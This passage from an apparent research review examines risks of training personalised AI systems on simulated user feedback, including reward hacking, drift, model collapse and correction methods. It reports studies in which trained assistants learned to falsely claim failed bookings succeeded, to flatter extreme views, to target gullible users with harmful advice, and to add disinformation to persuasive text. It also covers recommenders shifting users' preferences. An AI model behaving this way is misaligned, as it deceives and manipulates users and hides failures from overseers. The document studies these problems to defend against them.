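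Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that training can teach such behaviour. They started with Llama 3 8B, a model that had already received safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used about 128,000 starting situations in four settings:

- In a therapy-like chat, users wanted to do something harmful and approved if the assistant supported them. The assistant learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use.
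- In a booking service, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and users tended to give negative feedback if the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to cast doubt on the trip.
- Some users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the conversation highly.
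- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The assistant learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

In the booking case, even a careful user might approve of the false claim if they could not see that the booking had failed. A simulator with the same limited view would approve of it too, however accurately it modelled the traveller's tastes.

To test whether the assistant would treat some users differently, the researchers divided the therapy-chat users into two groups. Background descriptions implied that some were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that others made their own decisions. Only the first group gave positive feedback to harmful answers. Even when this group made up 2% of users, the assistant learned to behave harmfully towards them and appropriately towards everyone else. This happened even when the descriptions no longer stated that these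 users were gullible.

Scores on published tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often stayed the same after training, so these tests missed most of the change. The assistant trained on simulated users, 2% of whom were vulnerable, scored no worse than the original. Adding safety training improved some test scores without removing much of the harmful behaviour. Filtering out harmful conversations stopped the false booking claims, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking. When the researchers had a trained model reason before answering, it usually justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

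The same kinds of behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and preliminary runs with a different training method gave similar results. Williams and colleagues also point to an independent 2024 study in which training on real people's ratings of answers made a model better at convincing people that wrong answers were right.

The main limitation is that the researchers' own experiments involved no real users. Language models simulated users with vulnerabilities that the researchers had written into the prompts, and the researchers call the setting about first-time harmful choices unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what training does if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many such users exist or how strongly they would reward those answers.

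The result is directly relevant to personalised simulators because a personalised assistant may read the same profile that the simulator uses for judging. Williams and colleagues note that a system normally knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, but often knows something about its user. From the profile, the assistant can tell what the traveller likes and which simulator will score the answer, and it could learn to exploit the errors specific to that profile. No experiment described here has tested this with simulators built from real people's histories.

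### Training to win a simulated audience

Training on a majority vote can also teach harmful behaviour, even without any targeting. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. The model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o mini then read both versions as each of 20 personas, wrote down that persona's thoughts, and chose one version.

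One method trained the model on the version that the majority preferred. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the personas' thoughts. El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on products, candidates and articles outside the training set. The same simulated audience decided which version won, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. The table covers the text-feedback method.

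| Setting and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Type of harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
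| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts, and both increased. Of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, only disinformation in Llama's posts decreased. The prompts had told the models to stay truthful, but one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

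The abstract makes the gains and harms look more closely linked than the detailed results do. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen. Most of the absolute changes are also small. For example, the share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose by about a third of a percentage point. Still, harm rose in nine of ten combinations, which is hard to attribute to chance, and Qwen's pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales.

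Unlike Williams and colleagues, El and Zou tested one result with people. Participants compared product descriptions written by Llama before and after text-feedback training, and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated audience preferred them at a similar rate (55.9%), so the simulator closely predicted how often people would find the trained model's pitches more persuasive.

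However, a persuaded buyer who wanted silicone could still be disappointed when the case arrives. A simulator that perfectly predicts a person's first reaction therefore rewards the person's mistakes too, which count as part of X in the equation above. Predicting clicks, ratings or choices more accurately will not fix this error if people give that feedback before they can tell whether the answer was good.

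El and Zou also ran the experiments with an audience defined by demographic profiles instead of biographies. None of the audiences represented real individuals, and the human check covered one model in one setting.

### When the same simulator scores the result

Reward hacking is hardest to see when the same simulator supplies the training reward and measures the improvement. In the example with 100 drafts, the simulator would score the winning reply at 3.5 every time, though the real value is 1.8. Repeating the evaluation with more users would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

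A second judge helps to the extent that its errors differ from the first judge's. If the two judges' errors were unrelated, the second would on average give the winning reply its true score of 1.8. If their errors had a correlation of 0.58, roughly the overlap that Zerhoudi found between language models answering surveys, the second judge would score the reply about 2.8, which would reveal less than half of the exaggeration.

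*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) illustrates both the problem and the remedy. Its system learns which of six teaching styles, such as formal proofs or worked examples, a student prefers. For each question, it shows the student two answers in different styles and learns from which one they pick, as well as from earlier students' choices. GPT-6 Luna played all the students, each with a written profile that the system could not see.

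The system learned from GPT-6 Luna's choices as feedback, and the researchers also used those choices to calculate how good each answer was for each student, which determined the final score. An error in how the model simulated a student would therefore have counted as that student's true preference.

Puech and colleagues acknowledge this and checked for it in two ways. In one, two of them judged 204 pairs of answers on behalf of the described students. The model agreed with one judge in 74.0% of cases and with the other in 73.0%, while the two judges agreed with each other in 69.6%. One of the judges had written the student profiles, and neither was a student of the kind described.

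The other check repeated the whole evaluation with Jev, a judge model from TypeSafe. The final score was the share of avoidable loss that a method removed compared with showing random styles, so 0 meant no better than random. On three groups of new students, the new method scored 48, 44 and 46 with GPT-6 Luna, against 33, 38 and 38 for the best competing method. With Jev it scored 59, 55 and 53, against 45, 44 and 40. The new method beat the best competing method with both judges. But in the repeat, Jev both supplied the choices and determined the scores, so the evaluation was circular in the same way as before.

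A smaller comparison used different judges for selection and scoring. For each student, Puech and colleagues picked the best fixed pair of styles according to GPT-6 Luna and then scored that pair according to Jev. These pairs scored 85, 73 and 76 on the three groups, while the pairs Jev rated best scored 87, 83 and 83. The difference of 2 to 10 points is a direct estimate of how much a judge inflates the scores of its own selections.

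The loss was modest, partly because the system could choose only among 15 pairs of preset styles. A model that can write any text has far more ways to find a judge's errors. The two language-model judges agreed with each other on 81.4% of the 204 pairs, more often than the two researchers did. This may be because combining several runs for each verdict made the models' answers steadier, or because the models shared some errors. Checking one language model against another can't show which explanation is right.

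## Drift when simulated feedback is fed back repeatedly

Drift is a gap that grows over repeated updates between what a person wants and the preferences modelled by the simulator or the trained system. Unlike reward hacking, it can happen without training that pushes a system towards a higher score. Even a simulator that gives its best estimate of the person's preferences can cause drift if its answers go back into the record that developers use to build the next version.

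The gap can open in three ways. The simulator can go stale because the person changes. The trained system can drift from the person's preferences because it learns from the simulator and from reactions to its own recommendations. The person's tastes can also shift in response to what the system shows them. All three can produce the same pattern in the log. For example, if the log shows the traveller choosing the near hotel 90% of the time, up from 70%, the traveller may now care more about distance, the simulator may have filled the log with its own approvals, or the assistant may have stopped showing cheaper hotels.

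Staleness is the simplest of the three. Suppose the traveller's employer cuts the travel budget, and the traveller now takes the near hotel on only 40% of trips. After ten more bookings, four of them near the venue, the record has 39 near-hotel bookings out of 60, so a simulator that matches it exactly still predicts 65%. Using only the ten latest bookings would give 40%, but an estimate from ten bookings is typically off by about 15 points. Lin and colleagues list lifelong user modelling and the calibration of simulators among the field's unsolved problems.

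### The traveller's record in a loop

Suppose a simulator always approves the near hotel because that is the traveller's most common choice. Each round, a developer logs 50 of these approvals as if the traveller had made them. The recorded share of near hotels rises from 35 out of 50 (70%) to 85 out of 100 (85%), then to 135 out of 150 (90%). After ten rounds it is 97%, although the traveller's real share is still 70%.

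Sampling answers in proportion to the current record removes this bias, so the share stays at 70% on average. But if each answer joins the record before the next one, the record still wanders. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn: someone draws a ball from an urn of coloured balls, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. A chance run of near hotels raises the probability of the next near hotel, and nothing pulls the share back. It eventually settles, but at a random value. Starting from 35 near and 15 cheaper bookings, the standard deviation of that value is:

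√( 0.7 × 0.3 / 51 ) ≈ 0.064

About a third of such simulators would therefore end up more than 6 points from the traveller they started with. For a newer customer with seven near bookings and three cheaper ones, the standard deviation is 14 points. A check on population fidelity would not detect this drift, because the average over thousands of travellers stays at 70%.

Real choices limit the record's drift if they keep arriving. Once the record has grown from 50 to 5,000 entries, the standard deviation is about 6.4 points if every new entry is simulated, 4.5 points if one in ten is a real booking, and 1.4 points if half are. A small share of real choices eventually limits the drift too, but slowly, because each one has to offset a growing number of simulated entries.

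Adding real bookings each round only limits the damage from a biased simulator. If each round adds 50 automatic approvals and 50 real bookings, the recorded share of nearby hotels levels off at 85%. With only five real bookings per round, it levels off at 97%.

### Recommenders that learn from their own recommendations

Recommender researchers knew about this problem long before language models. Chaney and colleagues' *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) simulated users choosing items from recommended lists and trained the recommenders on those choices. According to *T-RECS* (2021), which describes a tool for running such simulations, each simulated user knew only imperfectly how much an item would benefit them, and an item's position in the list also affected their choice. Chaney and colleagues found that training on behaviour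 the recommender had shaped made users more alike without making them better off.

That result depends partly on the measure. Chaney and colleagues compared each user with the one whose tastes were most similar, but they calculated similarity from the algorithm's model of its users, which changes with each retraining. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) reports that a different but equally reasonable definition produced very different results in nearly the same simulation.

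*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* repeats the experiment with language models as the users. Its framework, RecLoop, simulated about 5,000 buyers of office products and 20,000 buyers of toys, each starting from a real Amazon history. In each of 15 rounds, a recommender showed every simulated user five items, the user picked one, and the recommender retrained with those choices added to its data.

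RecLoop compared two conventional recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, with two generative ones, TIGER and OneRec. A generative recommender represents each item as a short sequence of codes, from coarse to fine, and recommends an item by generating its sequence. In most cases, the recommendation lists covered fewer product categories as the rounds went on, whichever recommender produced them.

Exposure also became concentrated on fewer items. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if the system shows every item equally often and close to 1 if it shows a few items nearly all the time. On toys, it rose from 0.60 to 0.91 for SASRec and from 0.57 to 0.76 for Mamba4Rec, while TIGER and OneRec started above 0.9 and rose slightly. On office products, all four models ended between 0.97 and 0.99.

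Different users' lists also grew more alike, at least on office products. By the last round there, two users' five-item lists shared on average nearly two items under SASRec and less than one under OneRec. The paper concludes that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing, but its results are less clear on toys, where TIGER's lists overlapped least of the four recommenders' but OneRec's overlapped slightly more than SASRec's.

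The codes also show narrowing that a list of items can hide. In TIGER's recommendations for office products, the ten most common opening codes accounted for 27% of the items in the first round and 87% in the last. Users still got varied items, but from a few broad regions of the catalogue. Narrowing was less severe with a larger model. In the last round on toys, a OneRec model with 3 billion parameters still used 233 of the 256 possible codes at the finest level, whereas one with 0.5 billion used 70.

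RecLoop does not show how much real people's recommendations would narrow, because the researchers did not calibrate the simulated users against real behaviour and ran each configuration only once. Each simulated user also had to pick something from every list and always gave the model's most likely answer, so some of the narrowing may come from the simulated users and not the recommenders. Alongside the profile that the model revises at intervals, each simulated user keeps a fixed one written from the real history, which limits drift. The fixed profile would also slow the simulator's response to a person who had really changed.

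In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) tested what happens when real choices stay in the feedback loop. They split logs of films, books and local businesses by date and ran the later part as five periods. In each period, every active user received as many recommendations as they had really chosen items, and the system recorded every recommendation as a choice, which is equivalent to simulating a user who accepts everything. In a second version, half of the newly recorded choices were real.

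In their clearest result, a language model wrote lists of recommended films. When every new entry came from the recommender, recall, the share of a person's real choices that the list contains, fell by up to 6.2% between the first and last periods. When half the entries were real, recall rose by 23.7%. The model also gave its strongest attention to one of its own earlier recommendations for 86% to 92% of users when every new entry came from the recommender, compared with 45% to 65% when half were real.

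Park and colleagues conclude that real choices partly limit the drift, which fits the calculation in the traveller example. But the half-real version also received fresh information about what people were watching, which would help any recommender. Without a run on real choices alone, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the harm done by the simulated entries. Bias and invented content also persisted in the half-real version, though generally at weaker levels.

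In another of their tests, repetition did not correct a bad profile. GPT-4o inferred film viewers' occupations from what they watched and got 93% wrong. It described many as film critics, an occupation that does not appear in the data. The error rate was still above 93% after five periods.

Cai and colleagues' loop, by contrast, did not narrow towards popular artists, but no model retrained in it.

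A trained assistant can drift away from real users in a similar way, because the simulator determines which conversations the assistant practises. Suh and colleagues point out that role-played users behave predictably, so an assistant trained with one sees only a narrow range of situations. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the role-played user was largest on open-ended tasks such as creative writing (12.9 points) and editing (10.2), and was not significant on maths and coding. An assistant can stray further on tasks judged by personal taste, because they have no right answer to limit it.

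### Training on a model's own output

The best-known research on such loops is about models that generate text or images. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied models in which each generation learns from the output of the one before. They found that rare cases disappear first, and that over many generations the output converges on something with very little variety. They call this model collapse.

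Their simplest proof covers the traveller's case, except that the developer discards the old record each round and keeps only 50 new simulated choices. Eventually a round will, by chance, contain 50 identical choices, and every later round will then be the same. This takes about 60 rounds on average. The traveller's simulator has a 70% chance of ending up always choosing the near hotel and a 30% chance of always choosing the cheaper one. In the Pólya urn, the old entries stay, so the share settles somewhere in between.

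Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then on its own continuations of that text, and repeated this for several generations. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original text at each generation, performance degraded only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers do not usually delete their old data. The researchers trained sequences of small language models on children's stories, having each model write a new dataset as large as the original. When the new stories replaced the old ones, errors grew with every generation, and by the eighth generation one model was writing words like "possibilitant". Errors stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories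 to the old ones instead.

They also proved a version of this for linear models, which predict a number as a weighted sum of inputs. If data replace one another, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, the nth generation adds only about 1/n² as much, because it is a shrinking part of the whole:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

The traveller's growing record wanders only a limited distance for the same reason.

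A bounded error can still be large. In the same study, image models trained on accumulating data still got slowly worse and stopped producing details such as glasses. Replacing the data with ever larger sets of purely synthetic data did not prevent collapse either, so the original data mattered and not just the quantity. The "real" stories in the language experiment were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so that experiment tested the effect of keeping the starting data, even though humans had not written them.

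Researchers still disagree, partly because they define collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Gerstgrasser and colleagues do not count an error that rises and then levels off as collapse. But *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model with one trained on the same amount of real data, so a stable but much worse model counts as collapsed.

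The same difference explains some findings that seem to conflict. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that models kept their performance with 10% to 20% synthetic data over one to three rounds. The proof is about whether adding data keeps helping, while the experiment tested whether a few rounds did visible harm. According to *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), most theoretical work has studied training on synthetic data alone, which few developers would do.

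Researchers agree more about what protects a model and what it loses first. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations when too little fresh real data enters each cycle. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the most catastrophic scenarios avoidable, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously because it can harm marginalised groups most. In a personalised simulator, the rare cases are a person's exceptions, such as the traveller's 15 cheaper bookings.

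Simulated feedback also differs from text scraped from the web in that a company that runs its own simulator normally controls the loop and can know which model wrote each entry. This helps because, as *SynthSentry* (2026) points out, the known remedies assume a developer who controls the loop, knows which model produced the data, or has labels.

### When the system changes what the person wants

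So far the traveller's real share has stayed at 70% or changed for outside reasons. But an assistant that shows mostly near hotels might teach the traveller to dislike bus rides, raising the real share to 90%. A simulator refitted to the latest bookings would then be accurate, and the assistant would score well with it. Whether the assistant served the traveller well depends on whether it should be judged by the traveller's preferences a year ago or today.

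In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to measure such influence before a system goes live. They trained a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would move under a new recommender, and compared this with how they would move under one that recommends at random, a rough stand-in for no recommender. Their measure is how much users would have valued the new recommender's items with the preferences they would have had anyway. A recommender scores badly if it gets high engagement only from preferences it created.

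In their experiment, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, and one optimised only for the next choice did the same to a lesser degree. Their measure rated the long-term recommender 35% worse than the short-term one, which was 40% worse than a recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences. All the users were simulated, with an assumed rule for how tastes change, so the experiment shows that the method can detect influence but not how much real recommenders exert. The method would also count helpful influence as a deviation, such as when a recommender leads someone to love jazz.

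The later paper by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asks which version of the person a system should serve. In simplified form, three of the candidates are:

Current self: Σ R(aₜ ; θₜ)

Initial self: Σ R(aₜ ; θ₀)

Final self: Σ R(aₜ ; θ_H)

aₜ is the system's action at step t, θₜ is the person's state of mind at that step (θ₀ at the start and θ_H at the end), and R(a ; θ) is how highly the person would rate action a in state θ. The system tries to maximise the chosen sum. A simulator that updates with the person's latest choices corresponds to the current self, and one with a fixed profile corresponds to the initial self.

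Each choice of which self to serve can reward the wrong behaviour. In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He would rate the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. If the system scores each exposure by Bob's preferences at the time, converting him increases its total reward once it plans at least three steps ahead. Judging by his final self is worse, because his original objection is then ignored. The paper compares this with standard training on human ratings, where people judge an answer after it may have flattered or misled them.

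Relying on the initial self avoids that problem only if the starting point is good. If the developer builds the simulator when Bob is already a believer, the system will keep him a believer and try to bring him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Regular refitting may not fix it, because the system will have kept Bob a believer and he would ask for more of the same. The initial self can also be mistaken about its own future. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it.

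A recommender that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to change users for later reward, but it can favour clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and reduces trust later. Liu and colleagues take the opposite approach in RecoWorld, which rewards engagement over a whole session. This reward comes closest to serving the user's current self. A recommender trained on it could earn reward by moving the simulated user into whatever state keeps it watching, and the reward does not distinguish this from satisfying the tastes the user arrived with.

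Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidates and find a serious flaw in each. Under the most cautious one, a system is acceptable only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no system. Correct conference dates would pass that test easily, because last year's traveller and today's both want them. A policy of showing only near hotels would probably fail, because last year's traveller would also want to see the cheaper ones. Applied strictly, though, the test sometimes rules out every policy except doing nothing, as in Bob's case.

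## Ways to keep simulated feedback accurate

Most safeguards use a small amount of human feedback to check, correct or limit a much larger amount of simulated feedback. Developers can also reduce a simulator's errors before training on its feedback, by fine-tuning it on data from real users or correcting its rate of positive responses, but some errors will remain.

### Correcting an average with a few human answers

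A simulator that approves too often overstates how satisfied people are. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to remove this kind of bias from an average. People answer for a small random sample of the items, and the mean difference between their answers and the simulator's corrects the simulated average:

Estimate = (1/N)·Σ f(x̃ᵢ) + (1/n)·Σ ( yⱼ − f(xⱼ) )

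f is the simulator's judgement, N is the number of items that only the simulator judged, n is the number that both the simulator and the person judged, and yⱼ is the person's answer on item j.

Suppose a simulator judges 10,000 replies and approves 82% of them. On 200 other replies, people approve 70% and the simulator 80%. The mean difference is −10 points, so the estimate is 72%. The 95% margin of error is:

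1.96 · √( s²(y − f)/n + s²(f)/N )

The term s²(y − f) is the variance of the differences, and s²(f) is the variance of the simulated judgements. If the simulator and the person disagree on 36 of the 200 replies, the first variance is 0.18 − 0.10² = 0.17 and the margin is 5.8 points. The 200 human answers alone would give 70% with a margin of 6.4 points, so the 10,000 simulated judgements added about as much precision as 43 more human answers. A million simulated judgements would reduce the margin only to 5.7 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the simulator's errors. With 44 or more disagreements, the margin would be wider than without the simulator.

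*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) avoids that outcome by multiplying every simulated judgement in the formula by a number λ between 0 and 1, chosen to give the most precise estimate. A λ of 1 gives the original formula, and a λ of 0 leaves out the simulated judgements. In the example, a λ of 0.6 gives an estimate of 71.2% with a margin of 5.3 points.

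Divekar, who works at Amazon, tested this on shopping searches by estimating the share of relevant products among the top four results. With 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding 60,000 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet reduced it to 3.50 and cost $946. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, fewer than 20 more human-labelled queries would have had the same effect. But 3,000 judged queries gave nearly the same result and would cost about $47.

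In a working search system, the same method ranked two new versions above the existing one, using 8,400 model judgements and 100 human labels that took experts two hours. A live test confirmed the ranking, and the top version raised daily sales by 4.07%. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single ranking of three systems.

A weaker model helps less. *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2024) corrected search labels from Flan-UL2, an older open model. The corrected intervals contained the true score as often as they should with fewer than 20 human-labelled queries on one collection and fewer than 40 on another. The usual human-only method needed about 40 on the first and was still unreliable with 100 on the second. But the corrected intervals were no narrower than the human-only ones, and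 on one collection they were wider. The paper's other method, conformal risk control, gives each document an optimistic and a pessimistic label and uses the human-labelled queries to set the gap between them. It produced the narrowest intervals, and it can give an interval for a single query, which shows where the model's labels are uncertain.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions may not make an estimate more precise, but they cannot make it invalid as long as they are independent of the human answers used to correct them. A personalised simulator can easily break this condition. If its profile already includes the traveller's 50 bookings, it will predict those bookings better than new ones, and the correction will be too small.

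The developer therefore has to divide a limited number of human answers. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) compared ways of splitting 1,000 survey answers between fine-tuning a model and correcting it. Keeping 60% to 80% for correction gave the best balance of bias and precision, and correction brought the bias below 5%. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the same answers for both jobs. They divide the answers into parts, train a model on all but one, measure its errors on the part left out, and repeat this for each part. This gave consistently more precise results than a fixed split.

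A correction also goes out of date when the trained system changes. Suppose the assistant learns to write replies that the simulator overrates, so the simulator's approval rises from 82% to 92% while people's real satisfaction stays at 72%. Subtracting the old 10-point difference gives 82%, which wrongly suggests that satisfaction has risen by 10 points. The developer needs to ask people about the new replies after each update.

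The main limitation for personalisation is that the method corrects an average without changing individual simulated judgements. If the simulator wrongly rejects the €90 hotel, it will still reject it after the correction. The method could estimate one traveller's average satisfaction, but with 50 human answers and the same rates of approval and disagreement, using the simulator would only reduce the margin from 12.7 points to 11.5. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) makes the related point that a set of personas may match a population even when nobody can reliably match each persona to a real user.

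### Choosing when to ask the person

People will answer only a few questions, so it matters which ones a system asks. A simple rule is to ask the user when the simulator is unsure, for example when it gives a probability of 0.52 that they prefer the nearer hotel and 0.48 that they prefer the cheaper one.

In *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (2024), Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues tested a refinement of this rule, called LARA, on search labels. A language model estimates the probability of each relevance grade for every document, and a person labels the document whose two most likely grades are closest in probability. LARA then adjusts the model's probabilities to fit the human labels collected so far and uses the adjusted probabilities to pick the next document. When the budget for human labels runs out, LARA labels the remaining documents itself.

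The table shows results for 131 search systems on TREC-8, a collection with 86,829 labels. Each figure is Kendall's tau between the resulting system ranking and the ranking from all the human labels. The model was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

| Source of the labels | About 170 human labels | About 1,360 | About 10,850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only, starting with the top results | 0.547 | 0.699 | 0.913 |
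| Model only | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Model, with people labelling random documents | 0.788 | 0.789 | 0.806 |
| Model, with people labelling its least certain documents | 0.789 | 0.794 | 0.847 |
| LARA | 0.845 | 0.882 | 0.925 |

Asking people about uncertain cases helped little by itself, because a few hundred corrected labels make little difference among tens of thousands of uncorrected ones. Most of LARA's gain came from using the human answers to adjust all the other labels. The gain was also smaller where there was less to fix. On two other collections, where the model alone already reached about 0.95, around 940 and 4,900 human labels added only 0.003.

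LARA's adjustment pooled answers from many topics and assessors. A system that asked one traveller ten questions would have much less data to learn from, and Takehi and colleagues did not test that case.

This approach also misses errors the simulator is confident about. If the profile omits the 15 cheaper bookings, the simulator may give the near hotel a probability of 0.99 every time, and the system will never ask the user. The system therefore needs to ask some questions at random. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, by Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), studies this problem for platforms that rank language models by human votes. They proved that a better judge reduces the random sampling a platform needs, but that an imperfect judge cannot replace it entirely without making the results unreliable.

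PP-Rank also corrects for how the platform chose which questions to ask people. It weights each human answer by one divided by the probability of asking that question. Suppose a simulator is unsure about 1,000 of 10,000 replies and overrates those by 30 points, while it overrates the other 9,000 by 5 points. Its overall bias is 7.5 points. If people judge 100 replies from each group, the unweighted average difference is 17.5 points, so subtracting it would overcorrect. Weights of 10 for the uncertain replies and 90 for the others give the correct 7.5. In experiments with synthetic data, PP-Rank cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision.

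Confirmation prompts take less effort, because the person only has to approve a suggestion, but people may approve without reading. If 80% of a simulator's suggestions are right, and the traveller reads half of them and approves the rest unread, 90% of the suggestions will be logged as approved, and one in nine of those will be wrong. None of the systems described earlier that have confirmation steps measured how often people approve without reading. A developer could estimate this by sometimes asking the traveller to choose before seeing the suggestion, though that takes the traveller a little more effort.

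### Making the simulator harder to exploit

Corrections and questions help to detect errors, while other safeguards try to stop the trained system from profiting from them.

Randomness can make an assistant less likely to learn one simulated user's habits, as Zeng and colleagues found in tests with simulated customers. It is easy to add, but it can make a personalised simulator less accurate. For example, doubling the temperature lowers a 70% preference for the near hotel to about 60%. Varying how the simulated traveller writes is therefore safer than varying what the traveller prefers.

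Using several base models addresses the same problem, and it can also dilute errors that only one model makes. Mehri and colleagues found that the right pair of simulators behaved slightly more like real users than either did alone. But 30% of the pairs they compared behaved almost identically, and combining two that differed did not always help. For example, adding GPT-5.4 mini, one of the most distinctive simulators, to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the divergence from real coding users from 0.246 to 0.264. They measured only the simulators' behaviour and did not train an assistant on a mixture. They cite a 2023 study that trained task-oriented dialogue systems with several simulators, but none of the experiments described here trained an assistant with several personalised simulators.

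Averaging the scores of several simulators helps only where their errors differ. In the earlier example with 100 drafts, the winning reply was worth 1.8 to the traveller, compared with 2.5 with a perfect simulator. If the errors of six simulators have a correlation of 0.58, averaging their scores raises the value from 1.8 to 2.0. Adding more simulators hardly helps, and six already take about six times as much computing as one.

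Retraining the scorer as the trained system changes has stronger support. Gul and colleagues retrained their classifier every 25 steps, taking half of its training data from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier ones, so that it would learn to recognise new exploits without forgetting old ones. They counted a simulated conversation as valid if it was natural, covered the task, ended properly and met basic quality checks. The share of valid conversations was 46.2% with the retrained classifier, 20.7% with no naturalness reward, and 7.8% with a fixed classifier, which the system could exploit.

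Their method would be harder to apply to a simulator that judges satisfaction. Gul and colleagues knew which conversations were real, so they could label new training data for the classifier without asking anyone. Only the traveller can say whether a new reply was good, so each retraining would need more of the traveller's answers. They also trained a simulator rather than an assistant.

Developers can limit how far each update moves the model, usually with a KL penalty. The penalty restrains a correct simulator as much as a wrong one, and its protection is incomplete. Gul and colleagues trained their simulator with a small KL penalty (β = 0.001), and it still learned to exploit the fixed classifier.

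Finally, a developer can stop training when scores from people start to fall, even if the proxy reward is still rising. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the later decline of Zeng and colleagues' assistant, but the scores that showed this decline came from a simulated customer. None of the training experiments described here used people's judgements of new answers to decide when to stop. Self-EvolveRec came closest, since it scored each new version of a recommender on real past choices.

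The likely reason is the number of human judgements required. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approval from 70% to 65%, a developer needs about 1,400 human judgements of each version. Prediction-powered correction with a simulator like the one in the example would reduce that to about 1,000. A company could collect that many across all its users, but no single traveller would provide them.

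### Labelling and weighting simulated entries

Drift gets worse when a developer can't tell simulated entries from human ones. Each log entry can record whether a person or a simulator produced it, which version of the simulator and profile it came from, the probability the simulator gave, and whether the person confirmed it. A developer who later finds a fault in one version can then remove its entries. Recording this information takes little work if the system does it from the start, but nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards. Liang and colleagues at Adobe made a similar proposal, but it was not yet in use, and no experiment here measures how much such labels help. The evidence for them is indirect. Keeping real data in the training data limited both model collapse and the narrowing of recommendations, and a developer can only keep real data that is identifiable.

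Labels also let a developer give simulated entries less weight. Suppose a log contains the traveller's 50 real bookings, 35 of them near the venue, and 500 simulated approvals of the near hotel. If every entry counts equally, the recorded share of near hotels is 97%. If each simulated entry counts as a tenth of a booking, the share is 85%. If the 500 entries together count as ten bookings, it is 75%, closer to the real 70%. Limiting the total weight is safer than setting a weight per entry, because the simulator can keep adding entries.

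Divekar's method chooses such a weight, λ, from data. PP-Rank sets a separate weight for each pair of models that people compare, so the judge counts for more where it is more accurate. Sargent and colleagues proved that, with enough data, this is never less precise than using the human answers alone. A personalised system could similarly use separate weights for hotels and flights, or for groups of users whom the simulator predicts badly, although nobody has tested this. The guarantees cover estimates such as averages, rankings and regression coefficients, so they could apply to a simple model of how the traveller trades price against distance, but they do not extend to training a whole language model.

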